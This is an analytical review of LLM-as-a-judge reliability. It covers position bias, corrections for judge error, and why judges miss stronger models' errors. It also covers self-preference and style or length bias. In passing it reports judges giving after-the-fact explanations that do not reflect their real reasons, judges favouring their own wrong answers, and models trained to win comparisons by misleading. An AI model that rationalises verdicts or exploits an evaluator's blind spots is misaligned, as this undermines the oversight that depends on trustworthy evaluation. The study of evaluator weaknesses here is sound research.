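A judge that flips a coin is right half the time in each order, so its average accuracy is 50%. It is right in both orders on a quarter of the pairs, so its strict accuracy is 25%. A judge that always picks the first answer also averages 50%, because the correct answer comes first in one of the two orders. Its strict accuracy is 0%, because it is always wrong in the other order.

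| How the judge decides | Average accuracy | Picks the same answer in both orders | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin each time | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer answer, which is correct in half of the pairs | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer, which is always wrong | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The third row shows that strict accuracy above 25% does not prove that a judge can detect errors, since a judge could reach 50% by relying on length alone. A tester should calculate what simple rules, such as "pick the longer answer", would score on the test set. The chance level also depends on how ties are scored. Under JudgeBench's original scoring, a judge passes a pair even with one correct verdict and one tie, so a judge that chose at random among A, B and a tie would pass a third of the pairs.

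### Consistent verdicts can be consistently wrong

Swapping the answers also gives a consistency rate, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer both times. Testers can measure consistency without knowing which answer is correct, but a judge can consistently pick the wrong one. On JUDGEREVA-STANDARD, the set with planted errors, GPT-4o-mini picked the same answer both times on 80.9% of items but the right one on only 61.0%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 96.9% and 95.3%.

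| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.0% | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.3% | 11.7% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 14.4% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0% | 5.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.3% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

GPT-4o was more consistent across the two orders than Llama-3.3-70B, but it also preferred the flawed answer in both orders more often. A common safeguard is to run both orders and discard the pairs on which the verdict changes. This would remove 19.1% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but about a quarter of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong. The safeguard reduces errors from position preference but doesn't catch cases where the judge finds the rival answer convincing in either position.

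When a judge's verdict changes, exactly one of its two verdicts is right. Average accuracy is therefore strict accuracy plus half the share of changed verdicts. For GPT-4o-mini, that is 61.0 + 9.55, or about 71%. Reporting strict accuracy and the share of changed verdicts lets readers calculate the other figures. Strict accuracy also ranks judges fairly reliably. Across the six benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, the rankings of their seven judges had an average correlation of 0.87.

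### Checking that the judge found the flaw

A judge that guesses between two answers has an even chance of picking the right one. A judge may also pick the right answer because it objects to something harmless in the rival, while missing the real error. Such a judge will fail when the rival has the same error without the harmless feature.

Tang and colleagues make it much less likely that a judge will be right by luck. Their RankJudge benchmarks contain pairs of conversations about documents on machine learning, biomedicine or finance. In each pair, one conversation has a flaw in a single turn. The judge has to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, choosing from seven types such as self-contradiction, evasion or an invented answer. It gets credit only if all three are right. If each conversation had five turns, a random guess would have a 1 in 70 chance of getting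 credit.

The researchers generated the two conversations separately, because a judge that sees two nearly identical texts can find the flaw by looking for the difference. They also put the assistant in the same kind of difficult situation in both. For example, if the assistant in the worse conversation invents an answer to a question the document doesn't cover, the user in the better conversation also asks such a question, and the assistant says the document doesn't cover it. The judge therefore can't identify the worse conversation just by noticing an unanswerable question.

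Naming the type of flaw may matter less than finding it. When Tang and colleagues stopped requiring judges to name the right type, the ranking of their 21 judges barely changed (a correlation of 0.97 with the original), though the gaps between judges narrowed. Weak judges also tended to call every flaw "evasion", and the weakest used that label 41.6 percentage points more often than they should have. A judge that finds the faulty turn but mislabels the flaw gets no credit, so the full score understates how many flaws the judges noticed. For a simpler test, asking for the better answer and the location of the error would probably be enough.

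The scoring still depends on the labels. In a random sample of 120 pairs, the researchers found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels, mostly among the pairs that judges found hardest. They removed these 17 and also dropped the hardest 5% of the remaining pairs. Dropping hard pairs raises the judges' scores, but the ranking was nearly identical when the researchers put the hardest pairs back.

Li and colleagues took 100 explanations of correct verdicts from each judge and asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether each one named the planted error. An explanation that only called the chosen answer more accurate did not count. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 78 of the 700 explanations, and a human reviewer agreed with 68 of those rejections. Roughly one in ten of these correct verdicts therefore had an explanation that missed the planted error. The reviewer could see the model's decisions, which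 may have increased their agreement.

Because this check covers only correct verdicts, it can overrate a judge that is usually wrong. On the set of pairs that at least one judge missed, 75% of GPT-4o-mini's sampled explanations named the error, but it picked the right answer in only about 27% of the pairs. Multiplying these figures shows that it was right for the right reason on about 20% of the pairs. The same calculation gives 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The combined figure is the better one to report, though GPT-4o-mini's is based on very few explanations.

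### Explanations made to fit the verdict

An explanation that names the real error shows that the judge could detect it, but not that the error decided the verdict. The judge may have chosen an answer for its style and then cited the error to justify the choice. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested for this with pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences from the source. They showed judges each pair without labels, with true labels, with swapped labels and with an official-looking badge that carried no information. In another condition, the judge was given swapped labels first and then the true ones.

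Since the summaries stayed the same, any systematic change in the verdict or explanation must come from the labels. The researchers also compared explanations in cases where swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged, to see whether the stated reasons shifted to fit the labels. The reasons shifted substantially, which means the judges' explanations were partly based on information unrelated to the quality of the summaries.

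Tapwal and colleagues propose having the judge record its evidence before scoring. The judge writes notes on each summary and cites passages from the source. It then scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can no longer change, and the scores determine the ranking. This made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to the labels than asking for a verdict directly. The explanations may still misstate the reasons for a verdict, because the judge can already favour one summary when it chooses which passages to cite.

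When the error was planted, a tester can check more directly whether it caused the verdict by repairing only that error and running the pair again. If the judge still rejects the repaired answer as often as before, the error did not decide the verdict, even if the judge's explanation described it well.

### Correcting scores for the judge's mistakes

Developers often report the share of a model's answers that a judge accepts as if it were the model's accuracy. If the test has measured the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), they can do better. The judge accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones, so for a model with true accuracy θ the expected share of accepted answers, p, is:

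p = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 70%. If half of a model's answers are correct, the judge accepts 45% of all answers rightly and 15% wrongly, and the model appears to be 60% accurate. This judge overstates the accuracy of any model below 75% and understates it for any model above 75%, which makes models look more alike than they are. Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

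θ = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

When p is 60%, the formula gives 0.30/0.60, or 50%, which is the true accuracy. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The correction needs a judge that does better than chance (TPR + TNR > 1). It also needs human labels to estimate the two rates, and these estimates add uncertainty. Suppose the judge in the example marks 1,000 answers, and its rates come from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95% interval of about 10 points either side of the corrected 50%. If people had instead labelled 200 of the model's own answers and the developers had ignored the judge, the interval would have been about 7 points either side.

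A corrected judge is worth using only if it is already accurate. Lee and colleagues show that a judge equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be right more than about 85% of the time on each to estimate a model's accuracy better than the same number of human labels used directly, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of answers. At 90% on each, it does better only when the model's true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%.

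The assumption most likely to fail is that the judge's two rates are the same on the labelled answers and on the answers being scored. The share of correct answers may differ between the two sets, but the judge must be equally good at spotting the wrong ones in both. Convincing rival answers break this assumption, because rates measured on one model's obvious mistakes will be too high for a model whose mistakes are harder to see. Lee and colleagues accept that length and style may affect a judge, and suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers.

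### A correction that gave 174%

Li and colleagues applied the formula to JUDGEREVA-STANDARD, and 30 of the 35 corrected values were above 100%, which is impossible. For example, GPT-4o-mini's 95% accuracy on omission errors became 174%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the subsets for each type of error, which they say were easier than the full set used to estimate the judges' rates. This cannot be the main explanation, because the corrected values for five of the seven judges also exceeded 100% on the full set.

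The failure more likely happened because Li and colleagues entered the judge's accuracy into a formula that takes the share of answers the judge accepts. In pairwise judging, the equivalent is the share of verdicts for a given position, such as the first answer. If a judge is right 80% of the time in both positions, entering 80% gives (0.8 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.8 − 1), which is 100%. Any judge that was equally accurate in both positions would get 100%, however bad it was, and entering its accuracy on a subset where it did better than average would give a higher result. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the formula itself. A test with planted errors doesn't need the correction anyway, because the tester can measure the judge's accuracy directly.

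Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more serious failure in a test that used the formula properly. The test compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of rates widened this false deficit to 33 points, and nothing in the interval of 19 to 49 points indicated the error.

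The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J (TPR + TNR − 1), which is the denominator of the correction formula. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the rates, so sharing rates between models is riskiest when the judge is weak.

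Estimating separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method, PPI++, starts from each model's accuracy on a human-labelled sample of its answers and uses the judge only to adjust that figure. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, about three times the true gap. Fiedler recommends reporting both rates and J for each model, with intervals, before comparing corrected scores. Similar values of J do not guarantee a safe comparison. On maths questions, where the two models were practically equal and the difference in J was not statistically clear, the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind.

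### Wrong verdicts, right rankings

A judge that often errs on single pairs can still put models in the right order. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ranked 10 to 27 models on each of five benchmarks with known answers, using only pairwise preferences from gpt-oss-20b, which was given no reference answers. They combined its verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength s_i and sets the chance that model i beats model j at 1/(1 + e^(s_j − s_i)). On four of the benchmarks, the resulting ranking ordered only 6 to 9% of model pairs differently from the ranking by accuracy.

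The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, asks short factual questions, and gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of them. As a judge, it put 20% of the model pairs in the wrong order with pairwise ranking and 38% when it marked answers one at a time. Pairwise ranking beat one-at-a-time marking for three of the four weak judges on this benchmark, but with phi-4 as the judge it still put about 42% of the model pairs in the wrong order, where random ranking would give 50%.

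A ranking can be correct even when many verdicts are wrong, because unsystematic errors largely cancel out. Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly and model B answers 50%, independently of each other. Only A is right on 30% of the questions, and only B on 20%. If the judge picks the correct answer on 70% of these questions and splits its verdicts evenly on the others, A wins 52% of all comparisons, which is enough to rank it first given a few thousand comparisons. But if B's wrong answers are more convincing, and the judge picks A's correct answer over them only 60% of the time, A's share falls to 49%. B then ranks first, and more comparisons would only make the wrong order look more certain.

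Some of the judge's success also came from a clue other than correctness. In almost 60% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, yet the more accurate model still tended to win. One reason was that weaker models often failed to stop after their final answer and repeated it or began a new question. To test whether this caused the preference, the researchers added such repetition to answers without it and asked another judge, o3, to choose. Before the change, o3 picked the first answer 65% of the time. It did so 29% of the time when that answer had the repetition and 81% when the other one did.

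On 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, repetition had no clear effect, though a sample this small could miss a moderate one. This is mildly reassuring about the judge, since correctness seems to outweigh repetition when only one answer is correct. It is less reassuring about the rankings, because repetition helped the judge rank models by happening to be more common in the less accurate ones. A weak model that learned to stop without repeating itself would lose that handicap without answering any more questions correctly.

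These results support using a fallible judge to rank many models of clearly different ability. They are weaker evidence for using one to compare models of similar ability. Remeli and Hardt removed models that were within one percentage point of another in accuracy, although restoring them on one benchmark made the ranking only slightly worse. *The Progress Illusion*, by Xu, Gaur and colleagues, found that when models perform similarly, the judgments of every LLM judge tested correlated poorly with human judgments. Developers usually face this harder case, because they compare a new version of a model with the previous one.

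A good ranking does not help when each verdict matters separately, as when a judge picks one of several sampled answers for a user, because no later comparison offsets a mistake. Remeli and Hardt also did not test models trained to win comparisons, whose misleading answers would not be random. The small Llama model that outranked far more capable ones on Arena-Hard shows how badly a ranking can fail with such models.

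## How the strength of the answer-writing model changes what judges miss

A judge that catches most of a weak model's mistakes may miss most of a strong model's. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this by having 15 models judge one another's answers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o.

### Fifteen models judging one another

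The problems came from 12 benchmarks with known answers. There were 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 problems that required reasoning in ordinary language. Each generator attempted each problem 64 times, and its strength was the share of its attempts that were correct. The judges then marked a sample of these answers one at a time, without a reference answer, and wrote out their reasoning before calling each answer correct or incorrect.

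The judges missed more errors as the models that wrote the answers (the generators) improved. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The share of wrong answers rejected fell for nearly every judge and in all three subject areas. The share of correct answers accepted changed much less, staying mostly above 70% and approaching 100% for the strongest generators. Judges were therefore more likely to accept a stronger generator's answers, whether right or wrong.

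The true negative rate still fell as the generators got stronger when Zhou and colleagues used a larger judge or different prompts. They repeated the maths test with Qwen3-235B as the judge, and with Qwen2.5-72B under two other prompts, one asking it to solve the problem first and one asking it to check the answer step by step. The rate also fell for two judges that reason at length before giving a verdict, though apparently less steeply.

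### Do strong models just fail on harder problems?

Strong models get most easy problems right, so their mistakes come mainly from hard problems. A judge might miss those mistakes because the problems are hard, regardless of which model wrote the answers. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues calculated true negative rates only on problems that all 15 generators had got wrong at least once, so the 68% and the 17% come from the same problems. For each problem, they randomly chose one wrong answer from each generator, repeated the random choice eight times and averaged the results.

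When the problems were sorted into four equal groups by how often the generators solved them, true negative rates showed no clear trend from the hardest group to the easiest, except that the two judges that reason at length caught more errors on easier problems. Difficulty mainly affected judgments of correct answers, which judges rejected more often on hard problems. One reason is that a judge often compares the answer with its own solution, which may be wrong. In one case, GPT-4o calculated a probability as 1/5 and then rejected the correct answer of 1/3. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's rejections of correct answers involved a mistake of this kind.

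Wrong answer keys could also produce a fall like this. If the key to a problem is wrong, a strong generator's correct answer is marked wrong, and a judge that accepts it appears to have been fooled. Such problems easily pass the matching rule, because almost every generator seems to have failed them. But each problem contributes only one answer per generator, so if 5% of the keys are wrong, they can lower a generator's figure by at most 5 points. Wrong keys could explain the whole fall from 68% to 17% only if about half of the matched problems had them, which is implausible for established maths benchmarks.

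A more serious complication is that Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer. Models with similar training may make the same mistakes, and a judge that reaches the same wrong answer on its own will probably accept it however it is written. The trend also appears with judges from other families, so similar training cannot be the whole explanation. Still, an unrelated judge of the same ability might miss less than 17%.

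The extreme case is a model that judges its own answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged one another's wrong answers and their own to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written each answer. After adjusting for differences in how lenient the judges were and how easy each generator's errors were to accept, all six judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. A judge that accepts 40% of other models' wrong answers would then accept between 61% and 85% of its own. A tester measuring the effect of generator strength should therefore report self-judging results separately.

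### Contradictions and missing cases

Zhou and colleagues think that strong models' errors are harder to catch because the rest of the answer is consistent with them. A strong model makes a mistake early on, such as overlooking a case, and then reasons correctly from it. A weak model is more likely to contradict itself, which a judge can notice without solving the problem.

In one example, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both people pick 2 (1/36) or both pick odd primes (25/36). The answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added the probabilities of all of them, including the case it had just identified as giving an odd sum, and got 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the answer and calculated 13/18 itself.

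GPT-4o's answer to the same problem contained the claim that both numbers must be odd, which overlooks the case where both people pick 2. Everything after that was consistent, and the final answer was 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer and repeated the faulty claim in its explanation. It had shown that it could solve the problem but did not use that ability when the answer contained no obvious contradiction.

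To see whether this was typical, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradiction, basic mathematical mistakes and the lack of a final answer. It found these surface-level faults less often in answers from stronger generators. This fits the explanation but does not show that the faults caused the rejections, because other things also change as models improve. A more direct test would compare only wrong answers without these faults. If judges still missed more of the strong generators' errors, something besides the faults would have to be involved. GPT-4.1-mini is also acting as a judge, so if strong models' contradictions are harder to spot, it would report fewer of them even if they were just as common.

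*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about the cause. It examines how well a model's written explanation helps a judge tell whether its answer is right, using two small models at different stages of training. One was Tulu 3.1 8B, which learned first from example answers and then from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Judges accepted some of its wrong answers to school maths problems when they saw only the final answer. When they also saw the explanation, they rejected 71.7% of such answers from before the preference training and 60.2% from after it.

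The model was the same size throughout, so errors can become harder to catch even when the model doesn't get larger. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made the wrong explanations more fluent and so removed clues that they were wrong. This is plausible, but the training may also have changed which problems the model got wrong, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

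They also compared seven generators, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, on five benchmarks. The most accurate models' explanations tended to be among the least useful to the judges, mainly when the answers were wrong. The scoring partly accounted for difficulty by treating answers that the judges could assess from the final answer alone as a separate group. But each generator answered only 200 questions per benchmark, so a model that was right 95% of the time would give only ten wrong answers. This likely makes the figures for the best generators on the easier benchmarks imprecise.

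### Errors in competition proofs

The strongest generators in Zhou and colleagues' study are weak by current standards, and a program could check most of their final answers. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 harder problems from recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the problems required a proof or another open-ended answer. Fifty-two annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent over 500 hours grading 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps. They marked 780 of the steps as wrong, including any step that relied on an earlier mistake.

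The three generators then judged all the solutions. Each caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator, more often than errors by the other two, which agrees with the earlier result. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions. Self-judging does not explain this, since GPT-5 also caught fewer of Gemini's errors than of its own.

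The grading rule may have widened the gap, because once a judge has found one mistake in a solution, it can mark every later step that depends on the mistake as wrong without finding anything new. A generator whose solutions go wrong early therefore produces many wrong steps that are easy to mark. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most steps and got the largest share of them wrong, and only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct. Comparing only the first faulty step in each solution would avoid this problem.

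How much a judge misses also depends on its own ability. Qwen2.5-72B, which caught 17% of Qwen3-32B's errors, caught only 15% of the wrong steps in these proofs, while GPT-5 caught 79%. So strong models' errors can be detected, at least by a judge of similar strength. But even GPT-5 had trouble finding the first wrong step, which it identified correctly in 63% of the faulty solutions.

Some misses resemble the primes example. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one value, and an open judge, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out, and the same judge accepted it. In both solutions, the mathematics on the page could look sound, and the judge had to notice what was missing.

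Newer judges still accept many faulty proofs in advanced mathematics. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, accepted 251 invalid proofs and rejected only 17 valid ones. Nearly 90% of the invalid proofs that the two models accepted had errors of reasoning or structure, such as unjustified leaps, circular arguments and incomplete proofs. This is broadly consistent with judges overlooking gaps in coherent arguments, although the reasoning category also includes plain miscalculations.

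Acceptance rates are much less informative without human grades. In *LemmaBench* (2026), which uses research-level mathematics, GPT-5 accepted 3% of the proofs by Gemini 3 Pro, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 29% of the same proofs. Both judges accepted a smaller share of the proofs by Claude Opus 4.5 (2% and 17%). Those proofs may have been worse or only less convincing, and we can't tell which from the acceptance rates alone.

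### Errors planted by a better writer

Li and colleagues found that a stronger model is also better at writing a wrong answer on purpose when they rebuilt part of JUDGEREVA-STANDARD, their benchmark of planted errors. GPT-4o had written the original flawed answers, and they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write new ones for 200 of the questions, 50 for each type of error. They kept the questions, correct answers and instructions the same, and all seven judges evaluated both versions in both orders.

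Every judge did worse on Claude's errors by every measure. The average drop was 17.8 percentage points, and the largest was 40. The table shows each drop, rounded to whole points.

| Judge | Fabricated fact | Reversed relationship | Overclaim | Omission | Strict accuracy, all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38 | 22 | 17 | 12 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37 | 24 | 26 | 5 | 30 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40 | 22 | 12 | 16 | 34 |
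| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 13 |

Self-contradiction is unlikely to explain much of this, because each answer is only a few sentences long and has one deliberate mistake. The falls were largest for fabricated facts, at 33 points on average, and smallest for omissions, at 9, plausibly because a model with more knowledge can invent a more believable fact, while deleting a condition from a sentence leaves less room for skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not do especially badly on errors it had written itself, and it lost less than the other judges on most measures.

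Failed attempts to write a flawed answer could also lower the scores, because a judge choosing between two sound answers will be right only about half the time. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had identified about 97% of the fabricated facts in the full original set. Failed attempts alone would explain its 22-point fall only if nearly half of the new answers of this type contained no error.

The automatic subtlety score did not predict this difference. GPT-4o rated the new answers 3.88 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.82 for the original benchmark, but its own score as a judge fell 38 points on the new fabricated facts. A tester who uses a model to check that planted errors are subtle enough should therefore also try the errors on several judges. The choice of generator had less effect on the ranking of judges, which was almost the same on both versions for every type of error except omissions.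 For omissions, the scores on Claude's version were too close together to rank the judges reliably.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of fake citations, points in a similar direction. Two judges detected 72% and 73% of the fakes written by GPT-5.1, but between 87% and 94% of those made by altering existing entries. GPT-5.1 caught 66% of its own fakes, but with only 90 model-written fakes, its lower score could easily be due to chance. The study compares a model's inventions with mechanical changes, so it does not test whether stronger models write better fakes. It does suggest that testing a judge only on mechanical errors overstates how well it detects fakes.

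### When the weaker model has the right answer

In pairwise judging, the hardest case should be a strong model's wrong answer next to a weak model's correct one. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, tested this on three sets of maths problems. Eight open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters answered the problems and then judged pairs of answers. For each pair, the judge had to say whether both answers were correct, only the first, only the second, or neither.

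On problems where exactly one answer was right, the difference in ability between the two generators accounted for over 78% of the variation in a judge's accuracy. The best judge's accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the correct answer came from a much stronger generator, but judges were often right less than 20% of the time when it came from the weaker one. Stephan and colleagues concluded that judges are biased towards stronger models even when those models are wrong.

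A bias of this kind probably exists, but the 20% figure overstates it for two reasons. First, the judges had four options, so a judge that called both answers correct was marked wrong even though it hadn't preferred the stronger model's answer. Second, problems that a 2-billion-parameter model solves and a 72-billion-parameter model gets wrong are unusual. Some may mislead capable models, in which case a capable judge is likely to make the same mistake. Others may have a wrong answer key, or the weak model may have guessed correctly. Zhou and colleagues reduced this kind of distortion by comparing generators on the same problems, but Stephan and colleagues did not. They could have reduced it by pairing, on each problem, each model's right answer with the other's wrong answer.

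Part of the evidence for a bias is that simple programs could predict 70 to 75% of the judges' verdicts without checking any of the mathematics, using only the words in the two answers or sequences of parts of speech. This suggests that style influences the verdicts, but some verdicts are easy to predict for other reasons. If "both correct" is the most common verdict, for example, a program can do well by choosing it often. Word choice also indicates a problem's topic, and therefore something about its difficulty.

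Whatever its cause, the tendency to side with the stronger model helps a judge rank models. In Stephan and colleagues' study, the large judges consistently picked the better of two models, and the small ones did so for over 90% of pairs. But the same tendency makes a judge less useful for choosing between answers. On average, the judge's preferred answers scored only 0.3 points higher than the better model's answers alone when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, and 0.9 points higher when Qwen 2.5 14B was. Having the judge also solve the problem and taking a majority vote of the three answers worked at least as well on average.

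### How much a judge's filter adds

Developers often use a judge as a filter, keeping only the answers it accepts. How many of the accepted answers are correct depends on the generator's accuracy, θ, and on the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR):

share correct = θ × TPR / (θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR))

Suppose one generator is right 30% of the time and another 80% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either. Suppose also that the judge rejects 68% of the weaker generator's errors and 17% of the stronger one's, the rates at which Qwen2.5-72B rejected errors from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B.

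| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per 100 | 30 | 80 |
| Correct answers accepted | 27 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 22.4 | 16.6 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 55% | 81% |

The stronger generator is still more accurate after the judge filters its answers, but filtering raises its accuracy by only about one point, compared with 25 points for the weaker generator. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR / (1 − TNR), which is 2.8 for the weaker generator and 1.08 for the stronger. A generator that was right only 61% of the time, but whose errors were as easy to catch as the weaker one's, would match the stronger generator's 81% accuracy after filtering.

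The accuracies in this example are invented, and in practice the true positive rate would differ between the two generators. If the judge accepted every correct answer from the stronger generator, the share would rise only to 83%. The weaker generator also has to produce about 3.7 answers for each correct one the judge accepts, compared with 1.4 for the stronger generator.

Zhou and colleagues observed the same pattern when they used GPT-4o to filter answers to 181 maths problems of moderate difficulty. Filtering cut Gemma2-27B's accuracy lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. It helped generators of low to medium strength most and the strongest ones little, because GPT-4o mostly accepted the strongest generators' errors. This example was favourable, since filtering over each whole subject area closed 30 to 50% of the gap for most pairs of generators.

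Some of that narrowing would happen even if the judge caught both generators' errors equally well, because an accurate generator has less room to improve. If the judge had a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 68% for both, accuracy would rise from 70% to 87% for one generator and from 80% to 92% for the other, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 5. A reduction of 30 to 50% is therefore weak evidence by itself that the stronger generator's errors are harder to catch, and the direct measurements of true negative rates are much better evidence.

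Zhou and colleagues also suggest that a small generator with a strong judge can replace a strong generator. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time alone and 95.4% after GPT-4o filtered its answers. GPT-4o was right 95.2% of the time when it solved the problems itself. Judging took 193 GPT-4o tokens per prompt and solving took 482, so the combination could save money. But Qwen3-4B alone was already within 1.4 points of GPT-4o, so the example provides little evidence about much weaker generators.

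In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether an AI agent had completed its task. The programs accepted only 21 to 70% of valid solutions, depending on the model that wrote them, and rejected 79 to 96% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall. A strict check can still be a good filter if answers are easy to generate. A check that accepts half of the correct answers and rejects 90% of the wrong ones multiplies the odds of correctness by 5. If a generator is right 80% of the time, about 95% of the answers that pass would be correct, provided that the check caught the generator's own errors at that rate.

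When a team upgrades its generator, it should therefore remeasure the judge's true negative rate on the new model's errors before relying on the judge or retraining it. Comparisons between models can also suffer, as they did in Fiedler's test. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes an attempt to mark different models' proofs with cheaper judges, including Grok 4.1 Fast and gpt-oss-120B. The researchers gave up on these judges because they were either too inaccurate or significantly biased in favour of certain models.

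## How length, polish and confidence sway a judge

Strong models' errors are hard to catch partly because the reasoning around them is coherent. But strong models also tend to write longer and better-organised answers, so comparing answers from different models cannot show how much of a judge's leniency comes from presentation. To measure that, a tester keeps an answer's content fixed, changes only its presentation, and compares the judge's verdicts on the two versions.

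### When neither answer is wrong

The simplest test compares two answers with the same content. In a second paper, *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five judges pairs in which one answer used Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points, and the other used plain prose. The judges could call a tie, which was the expected verdict. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it chose Markdown minus the share in which it chose prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at 0.10.

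Two human annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on 30 of these pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Soumik concludes that the judges are biased and did not prefer Markdown simply because it was easier to read. Thirty pairs are weak evidence for this, but the gap between the humans and the judges at the top of the range is too large to be explained by chance.

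Length divided the judges more. When one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, Llama (0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) favoured the longer one, GPT-4o was neutral (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). All five could recognise real completeness, choosing the complete answer at least 88% of the time when the other had been cut short.

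These scores measure only how a judge chooses between equally good answers. Choosing the better-formatted one does little harm in a single comparison, though it can distort a ranking. Preferring a wrong answer because it is better presented does more harm, and testing for that requires pairs in which one answer is wrong.

### Crossing errors with styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is such a test for reward models. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong answer for most questions. For chat questions, the researchers had it insert a factual error, which people then checked. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. A fourth group of questions tests whether the reward model scores safe responses higher.

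Each answer then appears in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. In the three Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style. In the three Easy ones, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the three Hard ones, the wrong answer does. A reward model that responded only to content would score the same on all three levels, while one that always preferred the more elaborate style would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard.

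One question is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. The wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the short correct answer 4.48 and the short wrong one 4.47. Adding a closing remark about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66, an increase about 19 times the gap between the two short answers.

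| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
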